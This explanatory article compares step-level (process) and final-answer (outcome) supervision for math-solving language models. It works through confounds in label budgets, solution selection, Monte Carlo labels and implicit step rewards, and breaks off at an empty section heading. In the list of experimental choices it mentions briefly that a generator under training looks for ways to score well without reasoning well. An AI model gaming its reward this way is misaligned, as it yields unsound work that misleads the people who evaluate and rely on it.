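# Experimental confounds in comparing step-level and final-answer supervision

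## What the experiments compare and what has to be held fixed

Language models solve mathematics problems by writing out their reasoning in steps and ending with an answer. Training such a model, or sorting its good solutions from its bad ones, requires a way to judge the solutions. *Outcome supervision* checks only the final answer against the known answer. *Process supervision*, or step-level supervision, marks each step of the reasoning as right or wrong. Step marks cost more to collect and carry more information. Some published experiments find that they give better results, as one would expect, and others find a near tie. The experiments differ in so many other respects that their results are hard to compare.

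### One solution, labelled both ways

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI paper, reproduce a problem from their annotators' screen. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, the fraction equals 2/5, and the task is to find the numerator. The answer is 14. Here is a six-step attempt with a slip in it (made up for illustration):

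| Step | What the model writes | Step label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let the numerator be x. | correct |
| 2 | The denominator is 3x − 7. | correct |
| 3 | So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. | correct |
| 4 | So 5x = 2(3x − 7). | correct |
| 5 | So 5x = 6x − 7. | wrong |
| 6 | So x = 7. | depends on the convention |

A single outcome label marks the whole solution wrong because 7 is not 14. The step labels show that the error is in step 5, where the model doubled the 3x but not the 7.

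Step 6 follows correctly from step 5 but comes after a mistake, and research groups label such steps differently. Lightman and colleagues stop at the first wrong step and leave the rest unlabeled. In a DeepMind study, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators for the first major mistake and counted every step from there on as incorrect. Under either convention, the extra information is the location of the first mistake. An outcome label on this solution has two possible values, while a first-mistake label has seven (no mistake, or a mistake at one of six steps). On a solution with no mistakes, both kinds of label carry the same information, as Lightman and colleagues point out.

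The two labels can also contradict each other. Uesato and colleagues print a model's answer to a question about a man who changes his face mask twice on each outing and goes out three times a day. The model correctly computes 6 masks a day and 12 masks in two days, but it also writes that "there are 2 days in a day", so the outcome label is "correct" while at least one step label is "wrong". Such a solution is a false positive, and the *trace error* is the share of false positives among solutions with correct final answers.

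How often the answer and the reasoning conflict depends on who wrote the solutions and who checks them. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that such conflicts were extremely rare on 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the checker. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, found a wrong step alongside a right answer in 15.3% of the solutions in ProcessBench, a benchmark with human step labels. Step-level and final-answer supervision are quite different signals when the rate is 15%, but when it is near zero, step-level supervision is a more detailed version of final-answer supervision.

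### What the labels train

The *generator* is the model that writes the solutions. The labels are usually used to train a separate *reward model* to score them. A solution consists of steps $r_1, \dots, r_T$. The outcome label $y$ is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, and the step label $z_t$ is 1 if step $r_t$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) learns to predict $y$. A *process reward model* (PRM) learns to predict $z_t$ from the question and steps $r_1, \dots, r_t$.

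Outcome reward models (ORMs) and process reward models (PRMs) both read the full reasoning, and an ORM can also produce a score after every step. Uesato and colleagues trained their ORM to predict at each step whether the final answer was correct. For the fraction problem, their ORM would get the targets 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and their PRM would get 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The ORM has to learn from many examples that the first four steps were fine. Lightman and colleagues call this the credit-assignment problem and think it explains why their PRM did better.

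The ORM may still learn to judge individual steps, at least in easy mathematics. Uesato and colleagues trained theirs on outcome labels, but its step-by-step predictions matched those labels only 77% of the time and matched human step labels 85% of the time. They suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than computing the answer internally. They also warn that this may be particular to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom produces the right number.

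A reward model has two main uses. In *reranking*, or best-of-N, the generator writes N solutions and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest score. The usual baseline is *majority voting*, which takes the most common final answer among the N solutions and needs no reward model. The second use is training the generator to write solutions that the reward model scores highly. Here an experimenter can also skip the reward model and reward correct final answers directly.

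### Two results that seem to conflict

Uesato and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Their main result is that the two kinds of supervision give similar final-answer error. The error was 23.5% for the outcome-supervised model and 22.3% for the process-supervised one. When they used a reward model to help choose the answer, the error fell to 16.6% and 14.8%, respectively.

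Both pairs compare ways of training the generator, not an ORM with a PRM. The process-supervised model learned by imitating human-written solutions, and the outcome-supervised model learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer. The 16.6% and 14.8% figures both used an ORM as the reward model. The paper compares the reward models directly in a separate result. With the same imitation-trained generator, the ORM gave 14.8% error and the PRM 14.1%, a gap of about nine problems out of 1,319.

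The methods differed much more in trace error. Without a reward model, it was 19.8% for the outcome-supervised generator and 11.4% for the imitation-trained one. With ORM help, the figures were 12.4% and 4.4%. These estimates are noisy because the annotators often disagreed, but Uesato and colleagues concluded that outcome supervision is enough for correct answers, while correct reasoning needs step-level feedback or a reward model that imitates that feedback.

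About half a year later, Lightman and colleagues tested on MATH with a GPT-4 generator, using the reward models only to rerank its solutions. Their PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, with up to 1,860 candidates per problem. The ORM did only slightly better than majority voting, and the PRM's lead grew with more candidates. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidates each, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), credited the result to a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". That wording suggests the generator was trained on rewards, which the paper deliberately left out.

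Lightman and colleagues list three differences from the DeepMind study: a more capable base model, harder problems and far more step labels. They attribute the conflicting results to the number of step labels. In their own smaller experiments, a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision did better as the number of labels increased. The DeepMind PRM was trained on 1,560 labelled solutions, while its ORM saw 96 samples for each training problem, so this explanation fits the result of 14.8% against 14.1% well.

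Lightman and colleagues' explanation, a shortage of process supervision, fits the main DeepMind result less well. DeepMind's process-supervised generator had a complete human-written solution for every training problem, yet it came out only a point or two ahead. Lightman and colleagues also based their explanation on a curve for MATH, and didn't test whether more step labels would produce a larger gap on GSM8K.

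The comparison between step-level and final-answer supervision is still unsettled on GSM8K. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model that reached 63.73% accuracy with step rewards and 53.75% with answer rewards. They scored each step by comparing it with the calculations in the reference solution, so step feedback was as plentiful as answer feedback. But they also penalized the step-rewarded model for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference, and they describe no such penalty for the answer-rewarded model. The results therefore don't show how much of the ten-point gap comes from the step rewards and how much from the length penalty.

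### Three things "fair" can mean

That length penalty is a *confound*, a difference between the arms of an experiment that isn't being tested but could produce the result by itself. Lightman and colleagues name two in their large-scale comparison. The PRM and the ORM trained on different solutions, chosen in different ways. The answer check also marks false-positive solutions as correct, which may hurt the ORM.

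Whether false positives count as a confound depends on what one wants to know. Someone choosing between real answer checks and real step labels should leave false positives in, because they come with answer checking. Someone interested in whether finer labels help in principle would want to remove them. Lightman and colleagues lean towards removing them and invite readers to disagree. "Which works better" covers at least three questions, and each needs its own controls.

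To test which signal is better on identical solutions, the solutions, base model and training recipe must all match, so that only the labels differ. Lightman and colleagues ran this test at small scale, using the large PRM in place of human annotators. They drew between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and trained three series of reward models on them, using step labels from the large PRM, whole-solution labels from the large PRM, and plain answer checks. Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM beat answer checks, as one would expect if false positives do some damage. The large PRM was itself trained on step labels, however, so its step judgements may be better than the whole-solution verdicts derived from them.

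To compare the two signals at equal cost, the experimenter has to fix the labelling budget and let the number of solutions vary. Using the same solutions for both would be the wrong control, because step-level labels usually cost more per solution. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives averages of 7.1 and 13.4 steps per solution in two benchmarks, and estimates that labelling for a process reward model takes several times as much work as for an outcome reward model. However, Lightman and colleagues argue that where no answer key exists, a person can only judge a solution by looking for its first mistake, so both labels cost about the same.

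Some experiments test which form of supervision gives the better system when each side does its best. Each arm may use whatever data and methods suit it, but both should get equal effort. The large-scale comparison by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI is an example. They trained the process reward model (PRM) on solutions picked because an earlier version had wrongly rated them highly, and the outcome reward model (ORM) on roughly ten times as many solutions sampled at random. They call the two training sets "not directly comparable" and each model their best attempt. The result can help a developer decide what to build, but it can't show that the step labels themselves caused the difference in performance.

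An example with two invented figures shows how the three answers can differ. Suppose every tenfold increase in training solutions adds 5 points of accuracy to either kind of reward model, and a PRM beats an ORM by 3 points on identical solutions. Suppose also that judging one step costs the same as judging one answer, and that a solution has 7.1 steps. On the same budget, the ORM gets 7.1 times as many solutions, which adds about 4.3 points and puts it 1.3 points ahead. The PRM's builders could also choose more carefully which solutions to label. Lightman and colleagues estimate that doing so made their step labels 2.6 times as data-efficient, which would add about 2.1 points here and put the PRM 0.8 points ahead. The PRM's 3-point advantage on identical solutions is the same throughout. A test on identical solutions alone would therefore favor the PRM, which is the wrong choice for a team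 that has a fixed budget and doesn't select its solutions this way.

The choice of evaluation can also reverse a ranking. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) labelled the same 860,000 or so solutions in two ways. For the *Monte Carlo step label*, a model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the share of correct final answers sets the label. For the other label, a language model judges each step directly. In reranking eight candidates, the PRM with Monte Carlo labels did slightly better, averaging 65.9% against 65.3% across seven benchmarks, though plain majority voting beat both with 66.2%. The PRM with Monte Carlo labels was clearly worse at finding the first wrong step in ProcessBench, with an F1 score (a combined measure of how well it handles flawed and sound solutions) of 40.1 against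 46.5. An experimenter who saw only the reranking results might conclude that the choice of label hardly matters.

### The choices, in the order they come up

An experimenter settles most of this before seeing any result, roughly in this order:

1. The label budget. This fixes whether the arms match in solutions, in individual judgements or in money, and they can't match in all of these unless the two labels cost the same.
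2. The training solutions. Sharing them between the arms removes one confound but can bring in another. Lightman and colleagues thought it a mistake to train an ORM only on the solutions they had picked for step labelling, because so few of those reach the right answer. Lee and colleagues trained their mathematics reward models, ORM included, on that dataset, which may account for some of the ORM's weakness there.
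3. The generator and the base model. Lee and colleagues complain that earlier work in mathematics rarely built the competing reward models on the same base. Where the bases differ, a stronger one can pass for a better kind of label.
4. The scoring rule. A PRM produces a score per step, and someone has to turn those into one number before reranking. Lightman and colleagues multiply them and Lee and colleagues take the lowest. An ORM's single score needs no such rule, so a poor choice here handicaps only the PRM.
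5. The use of the reward. A PRM that picks well among finished solutions may still be a poor thing to train on, since a generator under training will look for ways to score well without reasoning well.
6. The test problems. With a shared base model, Lee and colleagues found a PRM ahead of an ORM in mathematics, and level with it when they trained and tested the same kinds of reward model on questions from 14 subjects.

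## Annotation budgets: what a step label and an answer check cost

Uesato and colleagues concluded that outcome supervision reached similar final-answer accuracy with less label supervision. Lightman and colleagues, describing the same paper, wrote that process supervision reached similar accuracy with less data. Both descriptions are fair because the two teams counted different things. Uesato's team counted the human-written text used to train each generator, which was one to four tokens (word fragments) per problem for a final answer and hundreds for a full solution. Lightman's description fits the reward models, since the process-supervised ones trained on far fewer solutions than the outcome-supervised ones.

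"The same budget" can therefore mean several things. Four units matter here:

- solutions: how many worked attempts a reward model trains on
- labels: how many separate right-or-wrong marks those attempts carry
- annotator time: how long people spend reading and marking
- compute: how much text models have to generate to build the training set, plus the training itself

Equalizing solutions, labels or annotator time usually unbalances the other two. In the large OpenAI comparison, the PRM trained on about 800,000 step labels across 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, while the ORM trained on 100 solutions per problem. If those covered the same 12,000 problems, the ORM had 1.2 million solutions with one label each, which is 16 times as many solutions as the PRM had but only 1.5 times as many labels. All the annotator time went to the PRM, because a program checked the ORM's answers.

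The 800,000 figure also understates what the step labels cost. OpenAI collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions, but didn't train the reward model on about a quarter of them, because they had been used for quality control or the labeller couldn't complete the task.

### The DeepMind reward models, unit by unit

The reward models of Uesato and colleagues are a more extreme case. They trained their ORM on 96 solutions to each of 7,118 problems. For the PRM, annotators read three solutions per problem and marked the first major mistake in each.

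| | ORM | PRM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 7,118 | 530 | 13 to 1 |
| Solutions | 683,328 | 1,560 | 438 to 1 |
| Labels | 683,328 | 9,856 | 69 to 1 |
| Solutions a person read | 0 | 1,560 | all on the PRM side |

Both label counts overstate the annotation effort. An annotator made one decision per solution, which determined the labels on all its steps, so the 9,856 step labels come from 1,560 human judgements. The ORM's 683,328 labels come from comparing solutions with 7,118 reference answers.

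The annotators did more than 1,560 readings. Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidate annotators and accepted 21. They collected labels for 675 problems, with three solutions per problem, and had 20% of the problems labelled twice to check agreement, which comes to roughly 2,400 readings. They then discarded the work of four annotators who disagreed with the others too often, which left 530 problems. To measure trace error, two annotators read each of 200 solutions from each of ten models, which adds 4,000 readings. A budget that lists only training labels would therefore leave out most of the human effort.

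The two reward models also share most of their training. Because they had so few annotated solutions, Uesato and colleagues started the PRM from the ORM's finished weights and trained it further at a learning rate 20 times lower than the ORM's, so the PRM had already learned from 683,328 answer checks before it was trained on any step labels. The ORM in turn started from the generator that had imitated human-written solutions, so the outcome arm also includes some process supervision. The experiment therefore compares an ORM with the same ORM trained further on 1,560 annotated solutions.

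These imbalances push in different directions:

- The number of solutions favors the ORM, though nobody measured by how much on this dataset.
- The number of problems favors the ORM as well. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, give an idea of how much this can matter. They spread similar numbers of solutions over different numbers of problems, and tested by reranking 128 candidates on 500 MATH problems. Eight solutions to each of 15,000 problems gave 61.3% accuracy, and thirty solutions to each of 3,750 problems gave 57.9%.
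- The choice of problems probably favors the PRM. Uesato and colleagues annotated only problems where the generator's majority answer was wrong, to get the most from each reading. The cost is that the annotated set has no problems of the kind the generator usually gets right, and those make up more than three quarters of the test set.
- The shared weights help the PRM, which would probably have been much worse if it had learned from 1,560 solutions alone. They also pull the two results together. A model that starts as the ORM and moves slowly on a small dataset is likely to end up close to the ORM, whichever kind of label is better.

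Given all this, the near tie in final-answer error (14.1% for the PRM and 14.8% for the ORM) is about what one would expect. Trace error was 3.5% for the PRM and 4.4% for the ORM, a difference of about two solutions when each was measured on 200. On 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH, which neither model had trained on, the PRM did worse, with 67.7% error against 65.4% for the ORM. These results support only the narrow claim that 1,560 annotated solutions add little to final-answer accuracy on GSM8K once a reward model has learned from hundreds of thousands of answer checks. They provide very little evidence about how one step label compares with one answer check.

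Uesato and colleagues also tried step labels that required no annotator time. Following earlier work, they used a rule that labeled steps by comparing their intermediate numbers with results from other solutions. Final-answer error was 15.9%, higher than with the plain ORM.

### Is finding the first mistake as cheap as a verdict?

Lightman and colleagues argue that when there is no answer key, finding the first mistake in a solution takes a person about as much work as judging whether the solution is correct. An annotator who reads from the top does the same reading for either label, so marking the first mistake adds almost no work. If they are right, much of this accounting is unnecessary.

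The extra time that step labels take depends heavily on whether there is an answer key. Suppose, for illustration, that checking a step takes 30 seconds, recording a mark takes 5, and a solution has ten steps and no mistakes. Without an answer key, a verdict on the whole solution and a first-mistake label each take 305 seconds, because the annotator checks every step and records one mark. Marking every step separately takes 350 seconds, about 15% more. With an answer key, a person can reach a verdict in 5 seconds by comparing the last line with it, so the first-mistake label takes 61 times as long. If a program does the comparison, the verdict takes no human time.

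GSM8K and MATH both have answer keys, so the argument doesn't describe what the labels cost in either paper. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge this, and the argument is about more complex domains, where they expect easy answer checks to disappear.

For an incorrect solution, a verdict can't cost more than a first-mistake label, because the label includes the verdict. But it might cost less. An annotator could solve the problem by a quicker route and compare results, notice that the answer is absurd (a negative number of pizzas), or spot a blatant error in step 8 without having checked steps 1 to 7. Each of these shows that the solution is wrong without showing where it first went wrong. How much time such shortcuts save is an empirical question. Lightman and colleagues argue from the structure of the task that the two labels cost about the same, but they give no timings.

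Their data collection also differed from the argument's setting in two ways. First, they gave labellers the correct final answer, because it sometimes helped people resolve their own misunderstandings. In the main phase of the project, about 87% of the solutions had wrong final answers, so labellers could tell these were wrong before reading the steps and spent all their time locating the error. Second, labellers sorted steps into three classes, which is more work than finding the first mistake. A "positive" step had to be correct and move the solution forward, while a "neutral" one only had to be correct and reasonable.

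The DeepMind annotators provide some indirect evidence on the other side. On the training solutions, which came from problems the generator tended to get wrong, they agreed on the first mistake 92% of the time. (That figure is slightly too high, since Uesato and colleagues had removed the annotators who disagreed most on the same problems.) On the evaluation solutions, which all had correct final answers, two annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether the reasoning was sound throughout. Most of those solutions were sound, so chance agreement would have been about 80%, and agreement beyond chance was weak (a Cohen's kappa of 0.34). Uesato and colleagues think agreement was lower here because a wrong answer usually comes with a fairly clear mistake, while flaws behind a right answer are subtler.

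This partly supports Lightman and colleagues. When the final answer doesn't show whether a solution is correct, judging the whole solution carefully is hard and unlikely to be quick. In such a domain, labeling the same solutions in both arms would take roughly the same annotator time. On GSM8K and MATH, it takes a lot of annotator time in the step-level arm and none in the final-answer arm.

Whether annotators see a reference solution also affects the price. DeepMind showed its annotators a full one, which presumably makes reading faster, while OpenAI withheld it to avoid steering them towards one method. DeepMind also first asked annotators to write a corrected version of the wrong step, but this richer label proved impractical because the task was hard to specify precisely and agreement between annotators was hard to measure.

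### Monte Carlo step labels

The other way to get step labels is to pay in compute. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, label step $t$ of a solution by giving a language model, the *completer*, the problem and the first $t$ steps and having it write the rest $N$ times. Besides the share of final answers $a_j$ that match the reference answer $a^*$ (the *soft* label), they use a *hard* label, which is 1 if any answer matches:

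$$y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of } a_j \text{ equal to } a^*}{N}, \qquad y_t^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the fraction problem from the previous section, the fourth step was sound and the fifth contained the slip 5x = 6x − 7. If we sample eight completions from step 4, perhaps six reach the correct answer, 14, so the soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1. Most completions from step 5 would carry the slip through to 7. If one of the eight corrects it and reaches 14, the soft label is 0.125, but the hard label is 1, the same as for the sound step.

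Wang and colleagues found this problem when they checked hard and soft labels against manual labels for 160 GSM8K steps. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels were 86% accurate at four completions per step. Adding more completions made hard labels less accurate, which they attributed to false positives, while soft labels kept improving. The researchers still used hard labels because these fit a standard training pipeline, and reported that reward models trained on either kind performed about the same.

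To price the procedure, suppose the steps of a solution are all equally long. A completion that starts after step $t$ of a $T$-step solution has to write $T - t$ more steps. Over all the steps, that adds up to

$$N\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t) = \frac{N\,T(T-1)}{2} \text{ steps, or } \frac{N(T-1)}{2} \text{ full-length solutions.}$$

With six steps and eight completions per step, labelling one solution takes as much generated text as 20 complete solutions. For a problem with 15 solutions, labelling adds the equivalent of 300 more, so the step-labelled arm generates 315 solutions' worth of text, 21 times as much as the 15 in the answer-checked arm.

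| For one problem | Answer checks | Human first-mistake labels | Monte Carlo step labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions in the training set | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Labels | 15 | up to 90 | 90 |
| Solutions a person reads | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Text generated, in full-length solutions | 15 | 15 | 315 |

All three columns have the same number of solutions, but any two differ in at least one other quantity. The ratio grows with solution length and is about 51 to 1 at 13.4 steps, one of the benchmark averages quoted earlier.

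A given project may need more or less compute than this. Wang and colleagues took 15 solutions from each of two generators, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and used a 7-billion-parameter completer for all of them, so each word of a completion took less compute than a word sampled from the larger generator. Hard labels can reduce the compute further, because one successful completion is enough to determine the label. If half of all completions succeed, an experimenter who stops at the first success needs about two per step on average, instead of eight. But the labels became much less accurate when the completer hadn't trained on the questions it was completing. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on an augmented version of the GSM8K and MATH training sets, so the method avoids human step labels but still depends on worked solutions.

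Wang and colleagues acknowledge that completion "demands a lot of computing resources" and say that it's still far cheaper than human annotation, though they don't give figures. That is plausible, but a comparison with an ORM has to weigh completion against the answer check, and there the compute matters a lot. They gave both reward models the same solutions, and their PRM was more data-efficient per solution, leading by about four points at 10,000 training examples. If compute were equal and solutions had six steps, the ORM compared with that PRM would be trained on about 210,000 solutions, more than the roughly 170,000 they collected for GSM8K.

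"Process supervision" is an odd name for this method, because no person or program examines the steps. For the 15 solutions above, a program checks the answers of 600 completions and the 15 original solutions, then condenses the 615 results into 90 step labels. Each completion, joined to the steps before it, is also a full solution whose answer has been checked. An ORM could train on all 615 solutions without generating more, although many would share their opening steps and so be less varied than 615 independent attempts.

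Chen and colleagues ran a fairly clean test of how much the completions help. Their reward model has two outputs, one that judges whether the steps so far are correct and one that predicts whether the solution will succeed. They kept the labels for the first output fixed, using DeepSeek-V3 (a large language model) as the annotator. For the second output they tried three kinds of label: the correctness of the final answer copied onto every step, as in the ORM of Uesato and colleagues; hard Monte Carlo labels from eight completions per step; and soft Monte Carlo labels from eight completions per step.

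On 500 MATH problems with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 128 candidates, copied verdicts gave 61.8%, hard labels 62.1% and soft labels 62.4%. With 512 candidates, the figures were 61.1%, 62.8% and 63.4%. Soft labels also helped an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, by 0.5 points at 128 candidates and 1.4 points at 512. On a Chinese college-entrance exam set, the same Llama model gained 0.4 points at 128 candidates and nothing at 512. Monte Carlo labels therefore seem to help a little, and on MATH they seem to help more when there are more candidates, but copied verdicts needed no completions. Since all three versions also had DeepSeek-V3's step labels for the first output, the test may understate how much Monte Carlo labels would help a reward model with no other source of step information.

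### Step scores from outcome labels alone

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, found a way to get step scores without generating completions. Their ORM consists of two language models, a trained one, $\pi_\theta$, and a fixed reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reward for a whole solution $y$ is

$$r_\theta(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

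where $\beta$ is a constant, 0.05 in their experiments. A solution scores highly if the trained model finds it more probable than the reference model does. Training raises this reward for solutions with correct answers and lowers it for the rest, so it only needs answer checks.

A language model computes the probability of a text as a product, one token at a time. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the part of the sum that belongs to step $t$ is the *implicit* reward for that step:

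$$r_t = \beta \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{step } t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})}$$

Here $y_i$ is a token and $y_{<i}$ is everything before it. Suppose the log-ratios in the three steps of a solution sum to 12, 4 and −30. Multiplying by 0.05 gives step rewards of 0.6, 0.2 and −1.5, which total −0.7, and the total is negative because of step 3. In the version of the method that trains on right-or-wrong predictions, this total corresponds to a 33% chance that the answer is correct.

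The running total of these rewards has a close connection to Monte Carlo labels. Write $q_t$ for the total up to the end of step $t$. Yuan and colleagues prove that

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}\right]$$

where the average runs over all the ways the reference model might finish the solution from that point. The proof is short. The quantity inside the average is $\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, which splits into a ratio for the steps so far and a ratio for the rest. Averaging the second ratio over the reference model's own completions cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and leaves the sum of the trained model's probabilities for every possible ending, which is 1. Only the ratio for the steps so far remains.

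So $q_t$ summarizes the possible endings without sampling them. It always lies between their average reward, which corresponds to soft labels, and their highest reward, which corresponds to hard labels. However, the proof shows that the average is exact only for the reward the model has learned. If the model has learned to reward the wrong things, $q_t$ will carry the same error.

Yuan and colleagues trained several versions of their model on about 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. They also trained their own reimplementation of Math-Shepherd on the same solutions. They then reranked 4, 16 and 64 candidates from each of three generators on 500 MATH problems. The table shows the average over those nine settings, except in the first row, which gives the average accuracy of the three generators without reranking.

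| What picks the solution | Labels it needed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a single sample) | none | 39.1% |
| The reference model's own probabilities | none for reward training | 45.8% |
| Math-Shepherd reimplementation | Monte Carlo step labels | 47.8% |
| Implicit rewards, KTO | answer checks | 45.7% |
| Implicit rewards, cross-entropy | answer checks | 48.4% |
| Implicit rewards, DPO | answer checks | 50.4% |

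The last three rows differ in the training objective. DPO learns from pairs of solutions, one correct and one incorrect, while KTO and cross-entropy learn from single solutions. The best version beat the Monte Carlo baseline by 2.6 points. Yuan and colleagues write that all their variants beat the baselines, but on these averages KTO scored below the Math-Shepherd reimplementation.

The second row is perhaps the most useful for budgeting. It uses a stock Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had not been trained as a reward model on any of these answer checks or step labels. Ranking steps by the model's own probabilities recovered most of the improvement over a single sample. The Monte Carlo labels, with all the completions they required, added 2 points.

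The paper's abstract says the method beat the baseline "using less than 1/38 of the training data". This is misleading because the figure is a ratio of compute, and both models trained on the same problems and solutions. Yuan and colleagues added up the arithmetic operations for collecting the data and training each model, and the Monte Carlo approach needed 38.8 times as many as the cross-entropy version. Their example has ten-step solutions and eight completions per step, which makes 80 generated continuations per solution, but most continuations are shorter than a full solution. Under the formula above, this example gives a ratio of 37 to 1, close to what they measured.

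Part of the saving is offset by extra computation at test time, because scoring a candidate now takes two models. The total time for generating and scoring candidates rose by half with a 7-billion-parameter generator and by a tenth with a 70-billion-parameter one. Yuan and colleagues found that they could drop the reference model when scoring without losing accuracy, at least when the reference model was already strong.

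It's less clear that the step scores made the difference. The two baselines that Yuan and colleagues retrained on their own data used step labels, but the ordinary ORMs in their comparison were existing models trained on other data. Training an ordinary ORM on the same 33,000 problems would have shown whether splitting the reward into steps helps or whether the two-model reward is a good way to train an ORM.

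Finally, they tested whether step labels could improve a model that already had implicit step rewards. They trained the DPO version further on the Monte Carlo labels from their Math-Shepherd reimplementation. The extra labels had no real effect, and average accuracy over the nine settings went from 50.4% to 50.1%. These averages are recomputed from the individual results because the printed averages, 49.3% and 49.2%, don't quite match them.

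Yuan and colleagues warn against concluding that step labels are useless in general. Their labels were noisy, and their training method, a step-level form of KTO, may not have been the best one. KTO had done worst of the objectives in their main comparison. The labels also came from answer checks on problems whose answers the model had already trained on, so they may have added little new information. A human annotator can mark a wrong step in a solution with a correct answer, which an answer check would miss, but this experiment had no such labels.

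## Training solutions: matching their number and selection

A labelling budget determines how many solutions a team can label, but the team still has to choose the solutions and decide whether the PRM and the ORM train on the same ones. Lightman and colleagues trained the two reward models on different solutions in their large-scale experiment, and on the same solutions with different labels in their small-scale experiment.

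### The large-scale experiment

Both large reward models are fine-tuned versions of GPT-4, and a single generator, also built on GPT-4, wrote all the solutions. The PRM was trained on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or about 6 per problem, while the ORM was trained on 100 random solutions per problem. The two training sets shared no solutions.

Lightman and colleagues collected most of the PRM's solutions in ten rounds. In each round, the generator produced a batch of solutions to each problem, the best PRM so far scored them, and a program checked the final answers. The researchers sent labellers the highest-scoring solutions that had wrong answers, then retrained the PRM on all the labels before the next round. This is *active selection* (the paper calls it active learning). When a solution with a wrong answer scores highly, the PRM has scored at least one step incorrectly, so labelling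 that solution should improve the PRM more than labelling an obviously wrong one.

This procedure left few solutions with correct answers in the training set. In a short opening phase, before the ten rounds, 85.1% of the solutions ended in the correct answer. In the ten rounds only 13.2% did, and these were included because the researchers added them by hand or the automatic grader made a mistake. Across the whole dataset, 14.2% of solutions ended in the correct answer.

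With 1,860 candidate solutions for each of the 500 test problems, selecting with the PRM gave the correct answer on 78.2% of problems (391), compared with 72.4% (362) for the ORM and 69.6% (348) for majority voting.

Lightman and colleagues say the two models are "not ideal for making an apples-to-apples comparison" because their training sets differ so much. OpenAI's announcement presented the large-scale gap without this caveat.

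The difference in training set size should favor the ORM, and the selection of solutions should favor the PRM. Selection may matter a lot because the test picks the highest-scoring of 1,860 candidates, which may be a rare flawed solution that the reward model badly overrates. The PRM was trained on solutions of this kind for ten rounds. The ORM was trained on 100 random solutions per problem, which would include few of them.

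This explanation fits the results on the easiest fifth of the problems. There, the ORM did slightly worse as the number of candidates grew, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it rated highly. The PRM did not decline on the same pool. Lightman and colleagues present this as a sign of the PRM's robustness, and it may be, but the large-scale experiment can't show whether the robustness comes from the step labels or from training on wrong solutions that earlier versions of the PRM had rated highly.

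### Why the ORM couldn't simply use the PRM's solutions

Selecting solutions by their final answer affects step-level and final-answer labels very differently, which complicates the obvious fix of training the ORM on the same 75,000 solutions.

In an invented example, a generator writes 100 solutions to a problem, 50 with right answers and 50 with wrong ones. Forty of the right solutions and 10 of the wrong ones look neat. In a random sample, four out of five neat solutions are right, so an ORM learns that neatness is a good sign. Suppose researchers instead select six neat solutions with wrong answers and one with a right answer, which is about the same share of right answers as in the real dataset. An ORM trained only on such sets would learn that neatness is a bad sign, even though the generator's neat solutions are usually right.

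This affects a PRM much less, because it learns from individual steps. Although 86% of the selected solutions had wrong answers, 73.1% of their labelled steps were correct. A typical wrong solution gives the PRM several examples of correct steps and one of a mistake.

Lightman and colleagues also trained an ORM on a mixture of the PRM's training solutions and random solutions. It did no better than the ORM trained on random solutions alone, which is some evidence that a lack of hard examples wasn't why the ORM performed worse than the PRM. The evidence isn't very strong, because they don't report the proportions of the mixture, and they chose the hard examples to fool a PRM, so those examples may not fool an ORM.

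### Stopping at the first mistake

Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first wrong step partly to keep the comparison simple, because labels on later steps would have given the PRM an even greater information advantage.

The rule also means that all of the PRM's extra information comes from flawed solutions, so the choice of solutions changes how much step labels help. If the generator gets half its attempts right, about 50% of randomly sampled solutions contain a mistake, or slightly more if some right answers come from bad reasoning. In the selected set, at least 86% do. A team that samples at random from a strong generator on easy problems would find few mistakes and would probably conclude that step labels add little.

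ProcessBench, the benchmark with human step labels, still follows the first-mistake convention, asking a model to find the earliest wrong step or conclude that every step is correct. It also found that existing PRMs generalised poorly to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. Its own PRM, fine-tuned on PRM800K, the released version of the human-labelled dataset, did better. This suggests the dataset is useful, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the labels and how much from the way the solutions were selected.

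### The small-scale experiment: one set of solutions, three kinds of label

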